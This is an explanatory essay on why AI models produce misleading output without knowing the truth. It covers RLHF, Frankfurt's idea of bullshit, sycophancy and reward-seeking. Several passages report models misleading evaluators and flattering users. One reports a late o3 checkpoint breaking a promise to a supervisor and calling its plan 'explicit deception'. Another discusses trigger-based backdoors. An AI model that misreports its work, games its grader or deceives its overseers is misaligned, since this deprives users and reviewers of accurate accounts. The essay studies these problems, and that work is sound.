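# Misleading outputs from AI models that do not know the truth

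## Lying, error and guessing, and how models are trained on approval

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants and coding tools train them further on approval, meaning an evaluator's judgment that an output is correct, whether or not it is. This training has made the models far more useful, but it can also lead them to produce wrong answers and code that convince the people who check them. Deception involves knowing the truth and hiding it. Many people would call these outputs deceptive, and some may be, but a model can also mislead people without having a right answer to hide.

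Suppose a delivery company asks a model for a program that finds the shortest route between two addresses, given a list of roads and their lengths. The model returns a program with a statement that it is correct. But the program mistakenly stops searching the first time it reaches the destination, when a route with more turns might still be shorter. A reviewer at the company has ten minutes to check it. She tests it on three maps of four or five roads each, gets the right route every time, and marks the program as correct. On a map of a real city, with thousands of roads and many possible routes, the program regularly returns routes that are too long.

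The reviewer sees the same screen whatever went on inside the model. At least four things could have:

- A lie. The model believes that the program fails on large maps, and it outputs the opposite. Lying, in the ordinary sense, is asserting something one believes to be false.
- An error. The model wrongly believes that the program works, and its output matches that belief.
- A known guess. The model has no verdict on large maps, and it has the information that it is guessing. The reply leaves this out.
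- No settled belief. Nothing in the model amounts to a verdict on the program, or even to a stable estimate of how doubtful the program is. The assurance is there because assurances of that sort tend to follow code, or because raters have liked them.

A known guess is easy to confuse with a missing belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) mentions the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. A sensible person gives this a probability of 50%, however the question is worded. A model making a known guess has something like this settled attitude. A model with no settled belief might give 50% for one wording and 90% for another, and neither number would help anyone predict its later behavior.

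Misleading output from a model that does not know the truth mainly takes two forms, known guesses and missing beliefs. In a known guess, the model does not reveal that it is guessing, but it has no hidden answer that anyone could extract. Output from a model with no belief on the matter comes closest to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Telling lies, errors, known guesses and missing beliefs apart in a real model takes experiments designed for the purpose, and the boundaries can blur. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers a model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The output would be a lie if the model has the information that the answer is false, but an error if the training changed which answer it treats as right when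 the trigger is present. The text would be identical in both cases.

The distinction matters because researchers could in principle extract a model's latent knowledge, meaning truths it has but does not report, by asking better questions or reading its internal states. These methods cannot recover a truth that the model does not contain.

### How training on approval works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The process starts with a model that has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and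 a convention on plant varieties. Developers first train such a model on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question and stops, and then apply RLHF itself.

The model produces several outputs for the same prompt. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. For the routing task, it might produce two programs, each with a short explanation.

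People then compare the outputs and record which they prefer, or rate each one separately. They work under time limits and often outside their expertise.

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every output that training requires, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a score. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

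P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If raters tend to prefer a faulty program with a clear explanation to a sound program with a clumsy one, the reward model that predicts them best will score the faulty program higher.

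In the last step, the policy update, the policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximizes the average score minus β times the drift, where β is a number they choose. The penalty limits how far a flawed score can move the policy from the starting model, but it does not correct the score. The cycle repeats many times. No one runs the routing program on a city map during this process unless the developers have made that part of the rating.

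*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is correctness, which experts can establish given unlimited time, but this is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is the rating that a hurried person gives. The third is the training score, which imitates that rating and inherits its weaknesses, and it is the only one that RLHF optimizes directly. In the routing example, correctness is whether the program works on every map, the rating is what the reviewer concludes from three small maps, and the training score is the reward model's prediction of her conclusion.

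Wen and colleagues found that student programmers checking code relied heavily on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers could therefore crudely approximate the students' judgment by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. This measure correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at 0.49. Correctness still counted for a good deal, but approval followed success on two easy tests somewhat more closely, and training a model on approval builds the same bias into its reward.

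Feedback from ordinary users can be an even weaker check of correctness, because a thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone. In a 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI described training on example responses, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes OpenAI's admission that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) in check. Herrmann and Levinstein write that RLHF makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

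RLHF is now one part of this stage of training. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book treats it as one component alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces predicted human preference. For code, the check can be a set of tests. This helps where the check is thorough, but an incomplete check can still reward errors. A test suite containing only small maps, for example, would give the faulty routing program full marks. Many outputs, such as a summary of a long report or advice on a contract, have no automatic check of correctness, and developers may use another language model as the rater. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that training can then unintentionally reward a model for appearing convincing to that rater.

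### What it means for a model to believe something

All four cases depend on the word "belief", and whether it applies to a language model is disputed. One workable definition, which implies nothing about consciousness, is a stable internal state that concerns a fact and shapes the model's answers across different contexts.

Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might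 be a good way for a model to predict the next word.

Their reply does not show that language models have beliefs, and they conclude that this is "largely an empirical matter". Some environments reward accurate beliefs, others reward inaccurate ones, and in some there is no advantage in having beliefs at all. This also applies to training on approval. If no rating ever depended on how a program handles a large map, the ratings did not reward the policy for forming a belief about large maps. It may still have formed one from other sources, such as the textbooks and programming forums in its original training text.

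Finding out what a language model believes is hard for reasons that do not arise with people. Someone who keeps buying shares shows that she expects them to rise, even if she never says it. A purely conversational model produces only text, and asking it what it believes yields more text shaped by the same training. Smith and colleagues add that we normally work out what an agent believes from its actions and what it wants. What a language model wants is as uncertain as what it believes.

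Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to look inside. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the representational approach, believing something centrally involves having a representation in the mind with the same content. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a representation in a model:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
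- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model marking "A is left of B" as true also marks "B is right of A" as true.
- Uniformity: it should take the same form across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model should draw on it in producing its output, so that altering it alters what the model does.

Each standard comes in degrees, and the two philosophers allow that there may be nothing in any model that meets them. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the standards using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Large models did well on accuracy and use, and training the probes on varied data gave directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so there may be particular questions on which a model has nothing that counts as a belief.

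The other way is to set the internals aside and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior. Smith and colleagues take this view, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested it. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict its answers to the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.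 Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that the number is a belief. That objection hardly matters for separating the four cases, because a state that reliably predicts answers across 16 prompts is stable enough for a model to lie about.

It is less clear how long such a state lasts. In another test, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities. A model could therefore become confident in the routing program on one run and doubtful on the next, given the same code.

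Conversation can also change a model's answers, even on elementary facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five such facts, including 2 + 2 = 4 and the roundness of the Earth. They used social pressure and general skepticism but offered no new evidence. Some models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers told them that they and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. Several newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended their commitments. The study doesn't show how common such conversations are. The answers also may not reflect a change in belief, since a person humoring a friend might say the same things without believing them.

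*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a model's support for a claim persists when the claim is considered alongside the model's other commitments. Across 12 models and three subject areas, it compares claims that a model held with equal confidence. In 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject, support for the less stable claims shifted more under challenge. A model can therefore give two answers with equal confidence but hold one more firmly than the other. This makes the difference between an error and a missing belief a matter of degree, and a confident tone does not show which of the two an answer is closer to.

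This also means that deciding whether language models have beliefs in general won't settle what happened with the routing program. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain how these models behave. They may well be right about the models as a whole, but a model could still rely on a shortcut for this one question. The accuracy standard also works only on claims whose truth the testers already know and the model has had every chance to learn. A model can have a firm belief about the capital of Spain but no comparable belief about whether forty lines of code it has just produced will work on a city map.

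## Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, and its use for language models

In *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a book in 2005), Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's state of mind. A liar says something he believes is false, so he must think he knows what is true. A bullshitter need not have any view about what is true. He chooses his statements to suit his purpose, and their truth is not his main concern.

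Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks at length about a great and blessed country whose founders had divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to see him as a patriot who has thought deeply about the nation's origins. He isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history.

A man who lies about the money in his pocket misrepresents both what is in the pocket and what he believes is there. Bullshit need not do either, because the statement may be true and the speaker may even believe it. The bullshitter always hides his purpose, presenting himself as someone trying to report how things are when he is doing something else. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and whose fault lies in how it was made. So checking whether a statement is true is not enough to identify bullshit.

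Bullshit can be careless or carefully crafted. Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge, once told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein answered in disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks this reaction was absurdly intolerant, if it happened as she told it, but he takes Wittgenstein to be objecting that Pascal made up the description, or repeated it mindlessly, without trying to get it right. Advertising and politics, on the other hand, employ craftsmen who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word exactly right for the effect they want.

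### Is bullshit worse for the truth than lying?

Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He argues that honest people and liars both respond to the facts as they understand them, though in opposite ways, while bullshitters ignore the facts. Someone who keeps asserting whatever suits him may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are, and Frankfurt thinks lying does less to weaken that habit. Bullshit can also extend further than a lie, because a liar has to fit one falsehood to the truths around it, while a bullshitter is free to fake the context too.

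Frankfurt's point about habit is a psychological claim, and he offers no evidence for it. Even if it is true, it concerns how bullshitting affects speakers and a culture. A liar may do more harm to a particular listener, because a liar can choose the most harmful falsehood. Bullshit is sometimes true, so a listener who acts on it may come to no harm.

Bullshit can be harder to deal with than a lie because questioning might get a liar to admit what she believes is true, but not a speaker who never formed a belief. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, adds that bullshit is also harder to prove. An accuser can compare a liar's words with the facts. A bullshitter who only hinted at something false can reply that she never said it, and the accuser then has to argue about what she meant to convey. Reitsma's point depends on treating bullshit as deceptive hinting, which deliberately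 sets aside the indifference to truth that Frankfurt considered essential.

Reitsma imagines three people making a television advertisement for an untested weight-loss pill. Ed and Winnie know that the advertisement is misleading. Edwina has never considered whether the pill is safe or effective, because she is absorbed in what will sell. A viewer could not tell from the advertisement which of them knew it was misleading. The reviewer of the routing program is in much the same position.

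### Objections to Frankfurt's account

The philosopher G. A. Cohen identified bullshit by what is said or written instead of by the speaker's state of mind. He counted writing as bullshit if it is "unclarifiably unclear", a phrase Reitsma quotes from him, even if its author sincerely cares about the truth. Frankfurt accepted this as another kind of bullshit besides the one he had described. Cohen's idea is attractive for language models because it can be applied without deciding whether a model has a mind. But it misses the outputs that matter most here, such as the statement that a program finds the shortest route on every map. That statement is perfectly clear, and a reviewer may accept it for that reason.

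Thomas Carson argued against the claim that indifference to truth is the essence of bullshit. His counterexamples are bullshitters who take great care to say only true things. For example, a press officer might have to answer questions about a failed project, knowing that journalists will check every sentence. If she spends five minutes making true statements that she has verified about the company's history and its commitment to safety, and never mentions the failure, most people would call her answer bullshit.

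Frankfurt has a partial reply, because he allows that a bullshitter pays attention to the facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he says. The press officer cares about accuracy because the journalists check it, and she would have no reason to care if they stopped. But this reply changes the definition. A bullshitter can now pay attention to the truth, as long as he is interested in it only because of what an audience might notice. This weaker definition fits language models better than the original.

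Frankfurt also gave up the idea that a statement cannot be both bullshit and a lie. In a 2002 reply to Cohen, quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025), he wrote that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring whether it is true, which makes it bullshit. If they also know of a defect that contradicts the advertisement, they are lying as well. A person can know something and not care about it. So even if the assurance about the routing program is bullshit, the model may still have a hidden verdict that the program fails, and showing that it has none takes separate evidence.

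If some liars are also bullshitters, it would help to know which. Stokke and Fallis compare three:

- Jerry doesn't want to go to Ben's for dinner, so he invents a dinner with his mother.
- Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago. She tells him that it is always raining there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite.
- An orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic. She has researched the story and firmly believes it is false.

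All three are lying. Most philosophers in the field would say that the orator is also bullshitting and that Jerry is not. It is harder to say whether Louise is.

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis explained the difference in terms of inquiry, the cooperative project of sharing true information through conversation. At any moment a conversation addresses certain questions. Louise raises the question of Chicago's weather and wants Tom to accept a particular answer. The orator does not care how anyone answers questions about Washington, since any story that made her look patriotic would do. On this account, Louise lies without bullshitting because she cares which answer the inquiry reaches.

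Their 2025 paper explores a different test, which puts Louise with the orator. A speaker who says something is not guided by the truth if two conditions hold:

- if she believed it to be true, she would say it for certain reasons; and
- if she believed it to be false, she would say it for the same reasons.

Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed what she said. If Jerry really had a dinner with his mother, he would mention it because it was true. Stokke and Fallis acknowledge that the test's result depends on which motives one attributes to the speakers. One could argue that if Louise believed what she said about the rain, she would say it partly because it was true. And if Jerry cared only about avoiding Ben's dinner, he would arguably be bullshitting too.

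Stokke and Fallis also describe a definition by Kenny Easwaran that is directly relevant to speakers without beliefs. Under one of its two branches, a speaker bullshits if she mainly wants people to trust her and believe what she says, but neither believes nor disbelieves it herself. A person passing off a guess as knowledge would meet this condition, as would a speaker with no settled attitude at all, provided that she could still want people to believe her. The dispute about machines begins with whether a language model can want this.

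### Can a language model bullshit?

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit, a term they prefer to lies or "hallucinations", the usual word for a model's fabrications. As Fisher (2024) explains, they define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They divide it into hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit, which is produced without that intention. Soft bullshit therefore lacks what Frankfurt called the bullshitter's one indispensable mark.

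Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce text that resembles human writing, which is different from aiming to convey truths. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's developers built it to come across as a normal conversational partner, and if this function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about the nature of the exchange. They accept that this step relies on controversial views about minds.

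Fisher thinks the comparison with bullshit is broadly right but doubts that even the soft version applies so easily. Indifference may itself be an attitude, not just the lack of one. She sets that problem aside and raises another, which is that a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach can form the word "hi" without greeting anyone. The wind and the stones have no concern for truth, but they aren't bullshitting because they aren't saying anything.

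Fisher's solution is to ask about a procedure instead of an attitude. A system engages in what she calls mindless bullshitting when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth. This excludes the wind and the stones, which do not answer questions, and fiction that a user has asked for. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a misstep at a local event in the summer of 1992, captured by photographers. A month later it replied to the same request that there was no record of the incident, though other users could still get invented accounts.

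Fisher argues that a model stops bullshitting once some process checks its statements before they reach the user, or replaces them with information from an outside source. This would hold even if the sources were poor and the result false, because the errors would then come from unreliable fact-finding, as they do when an honest person relies on a bad newspaper.

This makes the label easier to apply, because engineers can usually establish whether a system contains a checking step. But it also makes the label easy to avoid. Suppose the model runs its routing program on one map of four roads, gets the right answer, and then assures the reviewer that the program works everywhere. Even this poor assessment seems to be enough for Fisher, though it leaves the reviewer no better off. It is also unclear what counts as an assessment. Fisher wrote that, as far as anyone knew, language models assess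 how probable words are and not whether statements are true. But the probe studies described earlier found internal representations in large models that track truth fairly well and affect what the models output. If using such a representation counts as assessing a statement, a model might be bullshitting on some questions and not others.

A more basic objection is that a system incapable of caring about truth cannot be indifferent to it either. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* says that disregarding the truth requires being able to regard it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, objects that they apply Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent. Tigard reaches a similar view in a paper summarized by Ethical Psychology (2025). The outputs may resemble bullshit, but the models lack the aims that Frankfurt attributed to human bullshitters.

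The objection is strong as a reading of Frankfurt, who was writing about people with motives who give a false impression of what they are doing. But the two sides start from nearly the same premise. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, those who call the outputs bullshit point out that a lack of concern for truth sounds very like what language models produce. Much of the disagreement is about the word "indifference", which one side takes to mean an attitude and the other takes to mean an absence of concern. The disagreement does not affect what anyone should expect a model to output.

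Another possibility is that the bullshitters are people. A company that tunes an assistant to sound authoritative has intentions, and so does a student who hands in an essay the assistant wrote. If the company sells the assistant as a source of facts but cares only whether customers are pleased, Frankfurt's description fits the company well. This view assigns responsibility to those who can bear it. It explains misleading outputs less well, because many developers care about accuracy and spend heavily on it. A conscientious developer who relied on hurried reviewers could still end up with a model that misleads the reviewers.

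*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) treats bullshit as a way of producing statements that does not require a mind. Any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, produces bullshit. DeVilling counts a statement as bullshit when its confidence depends on the impression it makes and not on the evidence for it. This avoids the objection about caring, because a reward can be indifferent to truth in the sense that changing whether a statement is true, while keeping its appearance the same, leaves the score unchanged. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, so it cannot show to what extent real training rewards are indifferent to truth in this way.

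Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) want to define the bullshit of language models by features of the outputs, not by the process that produces them. Like Cohen's proposal, this makes it unnecessary to look inside the model. But Frankfurt's point about counterfeits counts against it, because an account that considers only the text cannot distinguish between a lie, an error, a known guess and a missing belief.

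### Does training on approval make the label fit better?

The label "bullshit" is a weak fit for a model that has learned only to predict the next word. Its training rewards matching text that people wrote, and since much of that text is accurate, the matching output is often true. In Fisher's example, "The capital of France is Paris" appears far more often than the same sentence with Berlin. Where people commonly repeat a mistake, the training rewards the mistake too. This is indifference to truth in DeVilling's sense, but the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the output. Such a model also doesn't reliably produce text that is presented as an answer. The base model that drifted from the president in 2006 to an internet gambling law was not passing itself off as an expert. It resembles Pascal as Frankfurt reads her, repeating a phrase she had picked up somewhere.

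RLHF uses people's ratings to shape a model's outputs, much as Frankfurt's craftsmen used opinion polls and psychological tests to find the words that worked. Before RLHF, training on examples of good answers also teaches the model to write like someone who has looked into the question. A user can then easily suppose that the model looked into the question when it did not, and so be mistaken about what it was doing.

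The job of an assistant also encourages bullshit. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. Users ask chat assistants about every subject, and DeVilling argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologized and agreed.

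DeVilling takes the exchange to show that honesty comes only with prompting. That is hard to be sure of, because the model's apology would read the same under two different explanations. The model may have had the information that it was guessing and left it out until challenged. Or it may have had no stable attitude on the matter and just agreed with the user, as it might have done if the user had wrongly told it that it had a clock.

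DeVilling also overstates how little truth counts in RLHF by saying that "truth carries no gradient", meaning that being right does nothing to raise the reward. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study caught some of the errors, so a reward modeled on their verdicts will favor correct programs on the whole, but only as far as evaluators can detect correctness. A policy trained this way, like the press officer with the journalists, has an incentive to be right where it will be checked. This reward encourages correct results on small maps, which reviewers test, but not on cities.

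Training on approval makes Frankfurt's account fit model outputs less well in one respect. Following a summary by Stokke, Fisher lists indifference to the audience's beliefs among Frankfurt's conditions for bullshit. The Fourth of July orator meets this condition, since he doesn't mind whether anyone believes him about the founders. Fisher sets it aside because models may have no attitudes toward users at all. But a reward that tracks approval depends on whether evaluators believe the output. That makes the trained policy more like Louise, who makes her sale only if Tom believes her about the rain. Stokke and Fallis count Louise as a bullshitter on their newer test but not on their account in terms of inquiry, so the newer test better supports calling these outputs bullshit.

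That test also suggests an experiment in which researchers check whether a model makes a claim as often when its internal state favors the opposite as when it favors the claim. The Bullshit Index, a numerical score for language models, relies on a similar comparison. Equal rates would be evidence that the truth, as the model represents it, is not guiding the output. But the comparison requires the model to have a belief in each case. If the model has no belief about how its program handles a city map, researchers would have to give it one, perhaps by showing it the results of a run on such a map, and then see whether the assurance changes. A change would show that the truth can guide the model once the model has it, but not that anything guided the original assurance.

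How well the label fits also depends on what each stage of training rewards. An automatic test suite that includes city-sized maps penalizes the faulty routing program however convincing its explanation is. But the same model may have learned to write the explanation from human ratings alone. In that case, training would have rewarded the model's code for working, but its assurance that the code works only for satisfying the reviewer.

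## How rewarding approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Some simple algebra shows how a reward for satisfying reviewers can make wrong outputs more persuasive. Let p be the chance that an output is correct, t the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve, which is their false positive rate. If each approval earns one point and each rejection earns nothing, the average reward is

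pt + (1 − p)f

Training can increase this total by raising any of the three quantities. Developers want it to raise p. Raising t is harmless and can be useful, for example when a clearer explanation helps a reviewer recognize a correct program. Raising f makes reviewers accept more errors.

Sometimes training on approval can't change p much. The model may lack the fact a question asks for, or the ability to write a program that works on city maps, and approvals and rejections may not supply what is missing. Any increase in reward then has to come from t and f.

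Suppose a model writes 200 routing programs before this training and 200 after it, and half of them work each time, so p stays at 0.5. The reviewers' verdicts change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|--|--|--|
| Working programs approved, out of 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Faulty programs approved, out of 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Overall approval | 55% | 77.5% |
| Share of approved programs that work | 64% | 55% |

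Approval rose by 22.5 points, but 15 of those points come from faulty programs, and a customer who installs an approved program is now more likely to get a bad one. A developer who looked only at approval might conclude that the model had improved.

For a given p, the share of approved programs that work depends on the ratio of t to f, which has fallen from 1.75 to about 1.2. If the ratio fell to 1, approved programs would be no more likely to work than rejected ones. A tidy layout and a confident tone often raise both t and f, and they make approval less informative whenever f rises by a larger percentage than t.

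The incentive to produce convincing errors is strongest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. If the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve rises by ten percentage points, overall approval rises by only one point when the model is right 90% of the time, but by eight points when it is right 20% of the time.

When wrong answers become more convincing, correctness also gains less approval. Each percentage point of correctness adds t − f percentage points of approval, and in the example this difference falls from 0.30 to 0.15. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies the same difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, for a grader that makes mistakes at fixed rates. Training favors correct outputs when the index is positive and wrong ones when it is negative. Human reviewers' error rates are not fixed, because a policy can change how often it fools them by changing how its outputs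 look.

A model's false positive rate can rise even when it misleads people less often. Suppose that 60 of the 100 faulty programs fail even on small maps, and reviewers approve 6 of them. The other 40 fail only on large maps, and reviewers approve 34. If training fixes all 60 obvious failures, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 85%, although reviewers approve 34 faulty programs instead of 40. To tell this improvement apart from growing persuasiveness, researchers have to track correctness as well, or compare wrong answers to the same questions.

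### Selection without a plan

None of this requires a model that intends to mislead anyone. If the reviewer rejects a program that fails on a map of four roads and approves one that fails only on a map of a city, training favors the second program. The model needs no information about the reviewer or about either program's faults, because her tests determine which program is rewarded.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the weight of the penalty for drift. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

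For example, suppose a model initially attaches a confident assurance to 10% of its faulty programs and a cautious note to the other 90%, and the assurance scores one point higher. If β is 0.5, the odds of an assurance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 45% of the faulty programs end up with one, even though the programs themselves have not changed. If β is 0.25, the figure is 86%.

Shapira and colleagues show that a trait becomes more common exactly when outputs with it receive a larger average multiplier than outputs without it. The trait could be flattery, length or a bug that small tests miss. The size of the change also depends on how much the model's outputs already vary, since selection cannot favor a trait that never appears. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, this process has almost nothing to amplify.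 By the same reasoning, questions for which a model has no settled answer should be especially vulnerable, because its answers to them vary more.

The same thing can happen without further training. In a method called best-of-N, a developer has the model produce N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If 10% of outputs contain a confident assurance and these always score highest, the best of 16 will contain one 81% of the time. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so it cannot have learned a plan for winning approval from it.

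Real training only approximates the mathematical ideal. It adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, so it can also change behavior on prompts that no one scored. But Shapira and colleagues' experiments support the basic prediction. Reward models often scored agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Optimization amplified this existing bias, and the differences in score predicted whether training would make the policy more sycophantic.

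Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

A model can earn a high score without convincing people if it exploits flaws that only the automatic score has. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization model trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, which learned to produce barely readable text that a person can reject. Convincing errors are more likely when the reward model has inherited a weakness from human raters, because the same features then raise both the score and people's approval. Wen and colleagues call this result "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry. In their human study, approval rose with little or no gain in correctness.

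### Models that learn what their grader rewards

Selection alone can produce convincing errors, but some models also learn what their grader wants. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes getting a lot of reward from pursuing it. It would call an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza a reward optimizer only if the agent reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Ordinary training rarely offers such a choice, since the reward normally comes with the task.

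In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave language models this kind of choice. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another; for the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The researchers then checked whose preference each copy followed when it wrote code.

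The documents had to describe both sides' preferences because, in early tests that gave only one side's, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please the users. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because such descriptions would have given the copies something to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They tested whether the model would follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on, while its preferences among the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

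One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it was given any documents, so the gap between 87% and 9% came mainly from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

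vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results, but it is evidence against assuming that this training always produces reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. That could explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, but the mathematical argument alone can't show that it does.

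Breaking the promise is much closer to lying than to having no belief. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model's written reasoning described its plan as "explicit deception". But a model could have information about its grader without having information about the right answer. For example, it could represent that reviewers test only small maps and still have no information about whether its program works in a city. It would then be aiming at approval without hiding a truth, much like Frankfurt's advertisers.

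### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Models often guess when they lack an answer instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that learning to predict text produces errors on rare facts, and that the usual ways of grading models then reward guessing. They develop the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

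"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a request for Kalai's birthday that told the model to answer only if it knew. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The varying answers suggest that it had no stable belief in any one date, but they don't show whether it had information that it was guessing.

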